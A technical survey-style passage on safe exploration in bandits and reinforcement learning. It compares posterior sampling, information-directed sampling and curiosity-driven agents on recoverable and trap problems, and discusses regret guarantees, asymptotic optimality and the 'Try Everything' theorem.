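*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a sampling agent searches for the best arm although it already knows of one that is almost as good. There are $n+1$ arms and $n$ hypotheses. Arm 1 gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ under every hypothesis. Under hypothesis $i$, arm $i+1$ gives 1 and the remaining arms give 0. For small $\varepsilon$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever. The sampling agent never pulls arm 1, because under every hypothesis some other arm is slightly better. It tries about $n/2$ arms before it finds the best one. Over $n$ rounds its regret is about $n/2$, compared with $\varepsilon n$ for the Bayes-optimal agent. With 100 hypotheses and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 50 compared with 1.

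Arm 1 is the cautious choice because its reward is very good whichever hypothesis is true. If the wrong arms gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the search would be the same but would lose about 5,000 in reward.

A sampling agent never takes the "inspect" action from the previous section either, because the best action is to try under "harmless" and to stay under "harmful".

These results depend on what counts as a single hypothesis. Leike and colleagues point out that if the class of hypotheses includes the Bayesian mixture of all the others, and the prior gives that mixture nearly all the weight, the agent acts Bayes-optimally most of the time. In the test problem, the mixture is a single hypothesis under which the action has a 5% chance of being harmless and a 95% chance of being harmful. An agent that draws it would inspect when that is worthwhile and would never try the action in the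 trap version. But finding the best policy under the mixture is the planning problem that sampling was meant to avoid.

### Keeping to one hypothesis for a whole episode

PSRL draws one hypothesis per episode rather than one per step. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows why with a chain of $L$ states. In each state the agent can leave the chain with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1, which the agent considers equally likely. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or go all the way to the last state.

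An agent that draws one hypothesis per episode reaches the end of the chain in half of its episodes, so it takes two episodes on average to get there. An agent that draws again in every state leaves with probability one half each time, so it needs on the order of $2^L$ episodes on average, or about half a million for a chain of 20 states. In nearly half of its episodes, this agent takes one or more steps right and then exits, which is not the best plan under either hypothesis.

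The same persistence would lead the agent to a catastrophe. If a trap replaced the −1, the committed agent would still reach the end of the chain in two episodes on average, while the agent that keeps changing policy would need half a million. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that when exploration follows one policy over long periods, "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". The paper doesn't test this warning, which is about coherent exploration in general, but PSRL fits the description and the chain shows how large the effect can be.

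When the harm is only one step away, commitment works differently. If the 100 rounds of the test problem are divided into ten episodes of ten, the agent draws ten times instead of 100, and its chance of trying the action at least once falls from 99.4% to 40.1%. However, if it draws "harmless", it tries the action in all ten rounds of the episode, whatever happens in the first. In the recoverable version, a bad draw then loses 1,000 instead of 100. If the action is harmful, the average loss over 100 rounds is about 401 with commitment and 99 without.

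For tasks without resets, Osband and colleagues borrow UCRL2's rule that the agent draws again once it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Trying an untested action once triggers a new draw, which limits the loss in the recoverable version to 100. Draws also become rarer the longer the agent stays, with 8 in the first 100 rounds and 15 in the first 10,000. Its chance of having tried the untested action is therefore 34% after 100 rounds and 54% after 10,000. The agent's safety here depends as much on how often it draws as on the probability of the dangerous hypothesis, but designers usually choose the schedule for speed of learning.

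Leike and colleagues describe a case in which commitment causes mistakes that never stop. A steady action gives a reward of 1/2 in every round. Taking the other action twice in a row gives no reward under one hypothesis, but under each of infinitely many others, this detour becomes worthwhile after a particular date. Taking the detour lets the agent refute hypotheses whose dates have passed, but there are always others with later dates. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent therefore goes back to check infinitely often. Each time, it takes both steps because it is following one drawn hypothesis, although it should turn back after the first. With future reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, continuing instead of turning back lowers the value of its position by at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, which is a tenth of that value when $\gamma = 0.9$.

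Leike and colleagues also prove that the probability of a serious mistake at any given time tends to zero, so these detours become rare. They expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step would remove this failure, given strong assumptions about discounting. However, drawing at every step performs very badly on the chain.

### How much of it is optimism

Although a sampling agent makes no deliberate effort to be optimistic, the theory treats it as a close relative of UCB. Let $U_t(a)$ be any upper confidence bound on the average payoff $f(a)$ of action $a$. Russo and Van Roy show that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is exactly

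$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(A_t) - f(A_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f(A^*) - U_t(A^*)\right].$$

The first sum is the amount by which the bounds overstate the actions taken, and it grows more slowly as the bounds tighten. The second is positive only if the bounds fail for the best action. The expression follows because $A_t$ and $A^*$ have the same distribution given the data, so $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same expectation and we can substitute one for the other. A UCB agent's regret is at most the same expression evaluated at its own actions, so a regret proof for UCB generally yields one for sampling. Since the sampling agent never computes $U_t$, the result holds for the best bounds anyone can devise.

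As with optimism, a larger possible loss weakens the guarantee without making the agent more careful. The guarantee also depends on the agent's prior. If the agent assigns a 5% probability to an action being harmful when 95% of such actions are harmful, its expected regret can be up to 19 times what the theory predicts from that prior.

To prove a guarantee that holds in every possible world, not just on average over the prior, theorists usually need the draws to be optimistic reasonably often, and they may have to alter the posterior to ensure this. In *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, Abeille and Lazaric (2016) show that for linear bandits with $d$ shared unknowns, the agent can draw from any distribution, not only a posterior, if it has a fixed chance of producing an optimistic draw and rarely produces one too far from the estimate. When a draw is optimistic, the resulting action either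 earns about as much as expected or yields useful data, much as in the argument for optimism. To secure that fixed chance, they widen the distribution by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which makes the regret bound larger than UCB's by the same factor.

The widening makes dangerous draws more common. Suppose the estimated value of a risky action is two standard deviations below that of staying. An agent that samples from the ordinary posterior rates the risky action higher in 2.3% of draws. With the same data, the widening for four unknowns raises this to 16%, and the widening for 100 unknowns raises it to 42%.

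Some of this is worth accepting, because *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) shows that, without widening, the condition behind the guarantee can fail if the agent has the wrong prior or the wrong model of the noise. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) connects the widening to tempering, in which the agent gives its data less than full weight. Suppose an agent starts at even odds that an action is harmless, and evidence of 19 to 1 against lowers that probability to 5%. Tempering with a power of one half would lower it only to 19%, so the agent would try the action nearly four times as often.

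Other variants add optimism directly. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes a version that adds a bonus to the centre of the distribution instead of widening it. In "feel-good" Thompson sampling, the agent shifts the posterior towards hypotheses under which the best available reward is high. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) introduced OPSRL, in which the agent makes several draws for each state and action from a widened posterior and acts on the most favourable. The number of draws grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, but the constants are large enough that ten states, two actions and 1,000 episodes of ten steps require about 190 draws for a 5% chance of failure. An agent in the test problem that made 190 draws and acted on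 the best would try in the first round with probability 99.99%. OPSRL also starts from a prior under which every untested action leads to a fictitious state with a higher reward than any real one, much as in R-max.

The extra optimism seems to be needed more for the proofs than for performance. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, apply sampling to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state without building a model of the world. The estimate for each step relies on the estimate for the next one, so if each is optimistic with probability $p$, the chance that all $H$ are optimistic is only $p^H$. For ten steps and a $p$ of 16%, this is about one in 100 million. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by using the highest of several draws to estimate the value of the next state, while still choosing actions from a single draw. In their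 experiments, the plain version with single draws throughout did better, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

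## Information-directed sampling: weighing expected loss against what is learned

A posterior-sampling agent tries an action equally often whether a mistake loses 100 points or a million. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that accounts for the size of the loss. Before each round, the agent works out how much reward each action would lose on average and how much the agent would learn from it, then chooses the mix of actions with the best trade-off between the two.

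### The information ratio

The expected regret of an action $a$ in the coming round is

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(A^*) - R(a)\right],$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward from $a$, $A^*$ is the best action and the average is over the posterior. The agent does not know $A^*$, but its posterior gives each action a probability of being the best. Entropy measures how uncertain it is:

$$H = -\sum_a \mathbb{P}(A^*=a)\,\log_2 \mathbb{P}(A^*=a).$$

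This is 1 bit if two actions are equally likely to be the best, and 0 if the agent is sure. The information gain $g(a)$ is the amount by which the agent expects $H$ to fall once it has seen the result of $a$. An IDS agent chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of its actions to minimise the information ratio,

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are averages over the mix.

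Information-directed sampling (IDS) values only information about which action is best. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a website can show a customer any number of products, and showing all of them is always best. An agent that valued any information about the customer would hide the favourite product to learn which one the customer likes second best, then hide that one too. An IDS agent shows every product from the start, because it already knows that this is the best action.

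If the ratio never exceeds $\lambda$, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\lambda H_1 T}$, because the agent can't gain more information than its initial entropy $H_1$. Given the same posterior, the ratio for IDS is never higher than the ratio for posterior sampling, so any upper limit on the posterior sampling ratio also applies to IDS.

In simulations with ten arms whose rewards were 0 or 1, IDS had an average regret of 18 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 28 for posterior sampling and 131 for UCB1. When rewards followed a bell curve, Russo and Van Roy used a simpler version of IDS based on variances. Its average regret was 58, compared with 69 for posterior sampling, but in the worst 5% of runs its regret was at least 158, compared with 127 for posterior sampling.

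### Why two actions are enough

The best mix never needs more than two actions. If we plot each action as a point, with expected regret on the horizontal axis and information gain on the vertical, the possible mixes fill the region between the points. Moving up or to the left lowers the ratio, so the best mix lies on the upper-left boundary. That boundary consists of straight edges, and a mix of the two actions at the ends of an edge can match the regret and information gain of any other mix on it.

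The agent can therefore find the best mix by checking every pair of actions, as *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) still does. Even so, the method is slow. With 70 arms, Russo and Van Roy's program took about 0.19 seconds per decision, while posterior sampling took 0.00003 seconds.

### Solving the test problem

In the test problem, staying has an expected regret of 0.05, because it forgoes 1 point with probability 5%, and it reveals nothing. Trying has an expected regret of $0.95 \times 100 = 95$ and removes all the uncertainty, which is 0.286 bits. If the agent tries with probability $q$, the ratio is

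$$\Psi(q) = \frac{(0.05 + 94.95\,q)^2}{0.286\,q}.$$

The ratio is lowest, at about 66, when $94.95\,q = 0.05$. Then $q$ is about 0.05%, and the first try comes after 1,899 rounds on average. The ratio would be about 1,600 if the agent tried with 5% probability, as in posterior sampling, and about 31,500 if it tried for certain, as an optimistic agent does.

For a general probability $p$ of harmless and a loss of $L$, the chance of trying is

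$$q = \frac{p}{(1-p)L - p}.$$

If the formula gives more than 1, or its denominator is zero or negative, the agent tries with probability 1. With a loss of 100, this happens once $p$ reaches about 98%.

The square in the ratio makes the agent cautious. Without it, the ratio would keep falling as $q$ rose, and the agent would try at once, however large the loss.

The expected totals are:

| Version and number of rounds | Stay throughout | Posterior sampling | IDS |
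|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable, 10 | 0 | −38 | −0.5 |
| Recoverable, 100 | 0 | −90.4 | −4.7 |
| Recoverable, 10,000 | 0 | 404 | 311 |
| Trap, 10 | 0 | −226 | −2.7 |
| Trap, 100 | 0 | −7,702 | −248 |
| Trap, 10,000 | 0 | −947,700 | −770,200 |

IDS does far better than posterior sampling in short runs. It does worse in the long recoverable run, because the gamble is worth taking there and the IDS agent delays it.

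At the best mix, trying adds $q\,((1-p)L - p) = p$ to the expected loss in each round, which is 0.05 points whatever the size of the loss. If a harmful try loses a million points instead of 100, the agent waits about 19 million rounds on average before trying, and its chance of trying within 10,000 rounds falls from 99.5% to 0.05%. The expected loss over those 10,000 rounds is nevertheless about 500 points, because it includes a very small chance of losing a million.

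IDS also handles two earlier examples better than posterior sampling does. When an action has a 99% chance of being harmless but otherwise loses a million, a sampling agent tries it 99% of the time and an IDS agent tries it about once in 10,000 rounds. With 50 risky actions that each have a 1% chance of being harmless, a sampling agent makes about 39 harmful tries in 1,000 rounds and an IDS agent makes about four.

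However, an agent that responds to the size of losses also responds to the size of promised gains. In the earlier example of Pascal's mugging, which offers a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a billion, the expected regret is about 1,000 for refusing and about 1 for accepting. An IDS agent, unlike a sampling agent, therefore accepts at once.

### Why the agent never settles on staying

An IDS agent with no other source of information always tries the alternative eventually, provided the loss is finite and the run is long enough. This happens because the ratio is infinite when an agent expects some regret and learns nothing, a convention that *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) states explicitly. Staying with probability 1 therefore has the worst possible ratio, even if the only alternative is terrible.

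Russo and Van Roy want this behaviour. In their example, one arm pays 1 half the time and another pays 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If an agent's choice depends only on its posterior, without randomness, and it picks the first arm at some posterior, it learns nothing there and so keeps picking that arm forever. If it instead picks the uncertain arm at every posterior, it keeps pulling that arm even when the arm is bad. In both cases regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run, which randomising avoids.

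The rule also does not depend on how many rounds remain, so an IDS agent is as likely to try in the last round, when the knowledge is useless, as in the first. Still, its average wait of 1,899 rounds is only one round less than the 1,900-round horizon beyond which trying is worthwhile for a Bayes-optimal agent. This difference is the same for any $p$ and $L$ for which $q$ is below 1. If the run is much shorter than 1,900 rounds, the IDS agent will probably never try.

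Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, account for the horizon by discounting future reward by a factor $\gamma$ per round, so a run has an effective length of $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also credit every action, even an uninformative one, with a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the remaining entropy. This makes the ratio for staying finite, so the agent can stay forever.

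They compared this version with the optimal policy when one coin is fair and the other is either better or worse. The standard form, which squares regret, gave up on the uncertain coin too early, and a form that gives information more weight did better. The test problem shows the same pattern. With their definition of information, the standard form tries the uncertain action only if the effective length exceeds about 3,800 rounds, twice the Bayes-optimal threshold of 1,900. An agent that minimises plain regret divided by information has exactly the Bayes-optimal threshold.

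The knowledge gradient instead values an observation by how much it should improve the next decision, multiplied by the number of rounds left. In the recoverable version this gives the Bayes-optimal choice, because one try resolves all the uncertainty. But if no single result could change the decision, the rule assigns no value to the first try, and the agent never makes it. Russo and Van Roy measure information in bits partly to avoid this problem, because evidence then counts even before it is strong enough to change a decision.

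### Losses that continue after the round

IDS tries at the same rate in the trap version of the test problem as in the recoverable version, because it counts only the points lost in the current round. In the trap version, a harmful try made with 10,000 rounds left loses a million points in total, but IDS counts only 100 of them. In both versions, it has a 99.5% chance of trying within 10,000 rounds.

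If the agent counted the whole loss, which is $100m$ with $m$ rounds left, its chance of trying at some point in the 10,000 rounds would fall to about 0.5%, and its expected total would improve from −770,200 to about −500. It would still do worse than an agent that stayed throughout.

Russo and Van Roy's regret bound does not cover the trap version, because it assumes that, under each hypothesis, an action gives the same distribution of results in every round, so nothing the agent does can change its later options. Hirling and colleagues also restrict their analysis to actions that leave the environment unchanged. They think that actions that do change it call for a different definition of information gain.

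### Inspecting before trying

IDS has a clear advantage over optimism and posterior sampling when the agent can learn the truth while losing few points. Suppose the agent can again inspect, which reveals whether trying is harmless. Inspecting gives as much information as trying and has a much lower expected regret, so the IDS agent never tries before inspecting. Instead, it randomizes between inspecting and staying. If inspecting loses $c$ points, the agent inspects with probability $0.05/c$ in each round, or always if $c$ is below 0.05. This probability is 5% for $c = 1$, the value used earlier, and 10% for $c = 0.5$.

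When an inspection deducts 1 point, the IDS agent's expected total over 10,000 rounds is about 498 points in both versions, close to the Bayes-optimal 499. Optimistic and sampling agents never inspect, so they still lose about 950,000 points on average in the trap version.

Russo and Van Roy prove a similar result for a problem with $K$ arms, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra arm never gives more than 1/2, but its exact reward identifies the best arm. Optimistic and sampling agents ignore the extra arm and search the others one by one, so their regret grows in proportion to $K$. An IDS agent pulls the extra arm once and then knows which arm gives 1.

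This advantage disappears if the information takes two steps to obtain. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an arm that reveals the best action when the agent pulls it twice, but gives no information on the first pull. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to make the first pull. In the test problem, suppose inspecting meant opening a panel in one round and looking inside in the next. Opening the panel would lose reward and reveal nothing, so the IDS agent would never do it. It would go back to trying blindly about once in 1,900 rounds.

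### Taking an action known to be harmful

An IDS agent inspects even though it knows that inspecting is never the best action. For the same reason, it may take an action that it knows to be harmful. If we replace "inspect" with a destructive test that reveals the truth but always loses 20 points, the IDS agent runs the test with probability 0.25% in each round, or after 400 rounds on average. Optimistic and posterior-sampling agents would never run it.

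If the damage recurred in every later round, the test could never be worth running, because the agent would lose 20 points a round for a 5% chance of gaining 1. But the agent would run it just as often, because it counts only the first 20-point loss.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show that avoiding bad but informative actions can be very inefficient. Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, use a version of their example with two unknown quantities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and three arms whose average payoffs are

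$$\theta_1, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\theta_1 + 2\varepsilon\,\theta_2, \qquad \theta_2.$$

The true values are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, so the arms give noisy rewards that average 1, $1-\varepsilon$ and 0. The agent soon learns $\theta_1$ well by pulling the best arm. But the near-equal arm would be better if $\theta_2$ were above one half, so the agent also needs to estimate $\theta_2$.

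A pull of the near-equal arm loses only $\varepsilon$, but its signal about $\theta_2$ is only $2\varepsilon$ times as strong as the worst arm's. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent needs 2,500 such pulls, at a total loss of 25, to learn as much about $\theta_2$ as from one pull of the worst arm, which loses 1. Optimistic and sampling agents quickly learn that the worst arm can't be the best and stop pulling it. Lattimore and Szepesvári conclude that the long-run regret of both rules can exceed the lowest achievable by any factor, depending on $\varepsilon$. Their result applies to very long runs on a particular problem, and both rules are close to optimal when judged by their regret on the worst-case problem.

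Kirschner and colleagues designed a version of IDS that uses confidence bounds instead of a prior. Once the data rule out every alternative with enough confidence, the agent pulls the arm that looks best. Until then it mixes arms as IDS prescribes, and the guarantees hold even if it considers only mixes of the best-looking arm with one other. Kirschner and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret grows at the lowest possible rate in long runs, provided the best arm gives some information. Its worst-case regret bound matches the best known bound for a standard optimistic algorithm. In simulations, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that an algorithm comparable to IDS on this example did much better than optimism and posterior sampling.

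In this example, reaching the lowest possible rate requires pulling the worst arm about $8 \ln n$ times in $n$ rounds, or roughly 110 times in a million. The loss is mild here, but it could be much larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a bad arm that was equally informative about $\theta_2$ would provide that information at a lower total loss even if each pull lost 20. If that loss represents harm to someone else, the efficient agent repeatedly causes that harm on purpose.

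### Whole episodes

In an MDP, an agent can apply the ratio to whole policies instead of single actions. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, which divides the squared expected regret of an episode by the information the episode provides about a chosen target, such as the best policy or the whole model. In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, Hao and Lattimore (2022) proved regret bounds for IDS in this setting.

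Planning over an episode solves the problem of the two-step inspection and makes the agent count losses up to the end of the episode. Suppose the trap version runs in episodes of ten rounds, with a reset that frees the agent from the trap. Trying gives the same information in any round but loses least in the last, because only one round remains. The IDS agent therefore stays for the first nine rounds and tries in the tenth in about one episode in 190. This is sensible if the reset works, but if the damage outlasts the reset, the agent has counted almost none of it.

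*C-IDS* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks in which the agent can't see the full state and has to infer a hidden context. It removes the square from the ratio and turns it into an objective, which is expected reward plus information multiplied by a fixed weight $\tau$. In a single round of the test problem, an agent with this objective would try only if $\tau$ were above about 332 points per bit. With a loss of a million, $\tau$ would have to be more than 3 million. A fixed weight can therefore rule out a risky action completely, which the ratio never does, but the designer has to decide beforehand how much a bit is worth.

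### Agents that seek only information

Some agents ignore losses while they explore. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes two, BayesExp and Inq. Both are designed for any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, a far larger class than MDPs. When exploring, each follows the policy that it expects to change its posterior the most. BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and its periods of exploration grow longer. Inq decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. The total information to gain is finite, so both explore less and less.

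In the test problem, these agents value trying at 0.286 bits whether a harmful try loses 100 points or a million. If they can also inspect, they have no reason to prefer inspecting to trying while they explore, because both reveal the same amount. If the inspection were even slightly unreliable, they would choose to try.

*Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) measures the difference in one simulated example. During exploration, average regret was 1.19 for choosing the most informative action, 0.65 for IDS and 0.54 for minimising immediate regret. In the final decision the order was reversed, with regrets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.24 respectively. The extra regret during exploration can be worth accepting in a simulator, where a bad trial does no harm. In the real world, exploring for information eventually leads BayesExp and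 Inq into traps unless the designer limits exploration to actions already judged safe.

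## What regret guarantees leave out: traps and rare large losses

The regret bounds for optimism, posterior sampling and IDS assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so they don't apply when there are traps. Many of them also limit only the average regret over many runs, which allows a small chance of a very large loss even without traps.

### Recovering from mistakes

No rule has sublinear regret in the trap version of the test problem. Suppose the agent tries in the first round with probability $q$ and otherwise stays throughout. Its regret is $(1-q)T$ if trying is harmless and $100\,qT$ if it is harmful. The larger of the two is smallest at $q = 1/101$, where both are about $0.99\,T$. Waiting doesn't help, because a try with $n$ rounds left has a regret of $T-n$ if harmless and $100\,n$ if harmful, so lowering one raises the other. Averaging over the posterior still gives linear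 regret, since the Bayes-optimal agent stays and has an expected regret of $0.05\,T$.

To get sublinear regret for posterior sampling outside MDPs, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the environment is recoverable. Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value the agent can still achieve after a history $h$, where value is a discounted average of future rewards. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*(h_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*(h_{<t})] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

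where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $h_{<t}$ is the history before round $t$. In other words, an agent that acts as badly as possible until round $t$ and then switches to the best policy must end up almost as well placed as one that followed the best policy all along. The recoverable version of the test problem meets this condition. In the trap version, if trying is harmful, the difference stays at 100.

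The condition also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the agent always needs ten rounds without reward to get from the worst state to one that gives a reward of 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst state has a value of about 0.35 instead of 1, however late the agent reaches it, so the environment isn't recoverable even though the agent can always get back. Leike and colleagues suggest a discount function proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which makes the agent look further ahead as time passes. The ten lost rounds then reduce the value by about 5% at round 10,000 and 0.5% at round one million.

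Their other main result, which needs no such assumption, is that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning the expected gap between $V^*(h_{<t})$ and the value of the agent's own policy goes to zero. This holds in every environment in the agent's class, as long as the class is countable and each member has positive prior probability. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets mild conditions, regret is also sublinear, but neither result gives a rate.

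Asymptotic optimality does not protect against traps, because $V^*$ measures what is still achievable from where the agent is now. After a harmful try in the trap version, even the best policy gets −100 per round, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. If trying is harmless, an agent that stays forever has a permanent gap of 1 and does not count as optimal. Any agent that is asymptotically optimal under both hypotheses must therefore try at some point. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion gives the agent no reason to avoid traps and even makes it explore them, in case they contain "hidden treasure".

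Without recoverability, regret can be linear even for an agent that knows the true environment. Suppose an action gives 1 extra point now but loses 0.1 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses have a present value of 0.9 points, which is less than the 1 point gained, so the agent takes the action. Its undiscounted regret then grows by 0.1 per round.

### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

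Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this observation. Their agents must perform well in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time and never reset. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments, the gap between $V^*$ and its own value goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments, the average of that gap over time goes to zero with probability 1.

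The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption: no way of acting in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. Individual rewards can still reach 1 infinitely often, provided they don't stay near 1 for most of the period the agent cares about.

The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma. Take any situation that a program could recognise and that keeps recurring, and any computable policy. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that policy from that situation, for any chosen number of steps, infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction:

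1. Suppose the agent follows the policy $n$ times and then never again.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the policy's next run, after which every reward is 1 forever.
3. The agent never makes that run, so it sees the same data in both environments and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second environment, it could get the maximum reward forever whenever the situation recurs. By the No Heaven assumption, it actually gets less, so the gap does not go to zero.
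5. The second environment is computable, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment after all.

A button that has done nothing in a thousand presses might bring permanently high reward on the next one. The first thousand presses can't rule this out, so the agent has to keep pressing.

The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some situation keeps recurring in which there is always a policy that would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy infinitely often, and the chance that the event has not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of destruction is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996%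 after 1,000. If its destruction becomes inaccessible instead, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, on the grounds that a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that make up a lasting share of all rounds. BayesExp is weakly optimal, and Inq is strongly optimal with a constant discount factor. Leike and colleagues proved that posterior sampling is not strongly optimal and left open whether it is weakly optimal, while Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues add that all three agents try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails. Posterior sampling does so because the hypothesis that the next run leads to heaven fits the data exactly as well as the truth does, so its posterior probability never falls to zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing that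 hypothesis and acting on it.

The theorem is less alarming than its title in two respects. It sets no time limit, so an agent might survive for longer than anyone intends to run it. "Inaccessible" also covers some harmless outcomes, such as someone fencing off every cliff. It covers dangers that fade, too. If the $n$th opportunity destroys the agent with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, the danger counts as inaccessible because that probability eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, and an agent that takes every opportunity has a 50% chance of surviving them all.

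### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal in general, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable and give an example. A steady action pays 1/2 in every round. Another action pays 0 until some unknown round $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that this switch never comes, and

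$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to a switch in round $i$, counting from round 0. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 has a value of 0.5.

In round 0, there is a 25% chance that the switch has already happened. If the agent tries the uncertain action once and goes back to the steady one after a failure, its expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875.$$

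This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on.

Now suppose the agent tries the action in round 100 and gets 0. That rules out every switch up to round 100, and the probability that the switch never comes rises to 102/103. If it never comes, another try costs a round and leaves a value of at most 0.45. If it does come, the value is at most 1. Another try therefore has an expected value of at most

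$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The steady action reveals nothing, so the comparison never changes and the agent never tries again. In fact, a failure in round 8 would already be enough, because the chance of a later switch is then 1/11 and the same bound is exactly 0.5.

If the switch comes in round 10,000, the agent will miss half of the available reward forever. It accepts this risk because it considers a switch after round 100 very unlikely. One of the paper's authors describes a similar choice from his childhood. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, even though this meant he could never find out.

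In this example, exploring loses at most half a point per try. The case for stopping is much stronger when the effects of a failed try are permanent, as in the trap version of the test problem.

### Learning when traps exist

The theorem applies because the agent's class includes an environment in which the next run of any policy leads to heaven. A designer who can rule out such environments can avoid the theorem's conclusion. For example, if the world has a fixed, finite set of states and its probabilities never change, the agent can stop testing an action once it has enough data. Cohen and colleagues chose the wider class because they don't think the real world has this form.

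A small hypothesis class is not enough by itself to make asymptotic optimality safe. The trap version of the test problem has only two hypotheses, and an asymptotically optimal agent still has to try. A safe source of information helps. If the agent can inspect for 1 point, it can inspect once and then do whatever is best. Its regret is then 2 if trying is harmless and 1 if it is harmful, however long the run. But if we add a hypothesis that the inspection is misleading and trying is highly rewarding despite a bad result, an asymptotically optimal agent again has to try.

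Whether regret is linear also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If we replace the two hypotheses of the trap version with their mixture, as in the section on posterior sampling, the best policy is to stay, so an agent that stays has no regret. The agent faces the same prospects as before, but the benchmark policy is no longer chosen with knowledge of the outcome. Linear regret in the original problem is therefore no reason to think that staying is a mistake.

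The Bayes-optimal policy avoids these difficulties, but it is NP-hard to compute when there are traps, even if there are few enough states and hypotheses to list. We can see this from a logic puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$". The agent walks through $n$ rooms and sets one variable to true or false in each. It has one hypothesis for each clause, all equally likely. Under a clause's hypothesis, the first choice that satisfies the clause takes the agent to a state where it receives reward 1 forever. If no choice satisfies the clause, the agent falls into a trap after the last room and receives reward 0 forever.

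While it is walking, the agent knows only that its choices so far have not worked, so its whole plan is a fixed list of $n$ choices. Its chance of avoiding the trap is the share of clauses that the list satisfies. Finding the list that satisfies the most clauses is MAX-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem would be easy if the agent could return to the first room, because two walks would always be enough. It could choose true everywhere on one walk and false everywhere on the other, and one of these would satisfy the clause, since each clause contains at least one variable, either plain or negated.

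Each hypothesis in the puzzle is easy to solve separately, so optimism and posterior sampling still take little computation. But the explicit optimism of UCB and the implicit optimism of posterior sampling both fail when the agent can't recover from a wrong guess. An agent could compromise by being optimistic when it can resolve its uncertainty with little loss and pessimistic when resolving it could cause a large loss. In the test problem, this agent would inspect if it could. Otherwise, it would choose "try" in a long run where it could recover from a mistake, and "stay" in the version with the trap.

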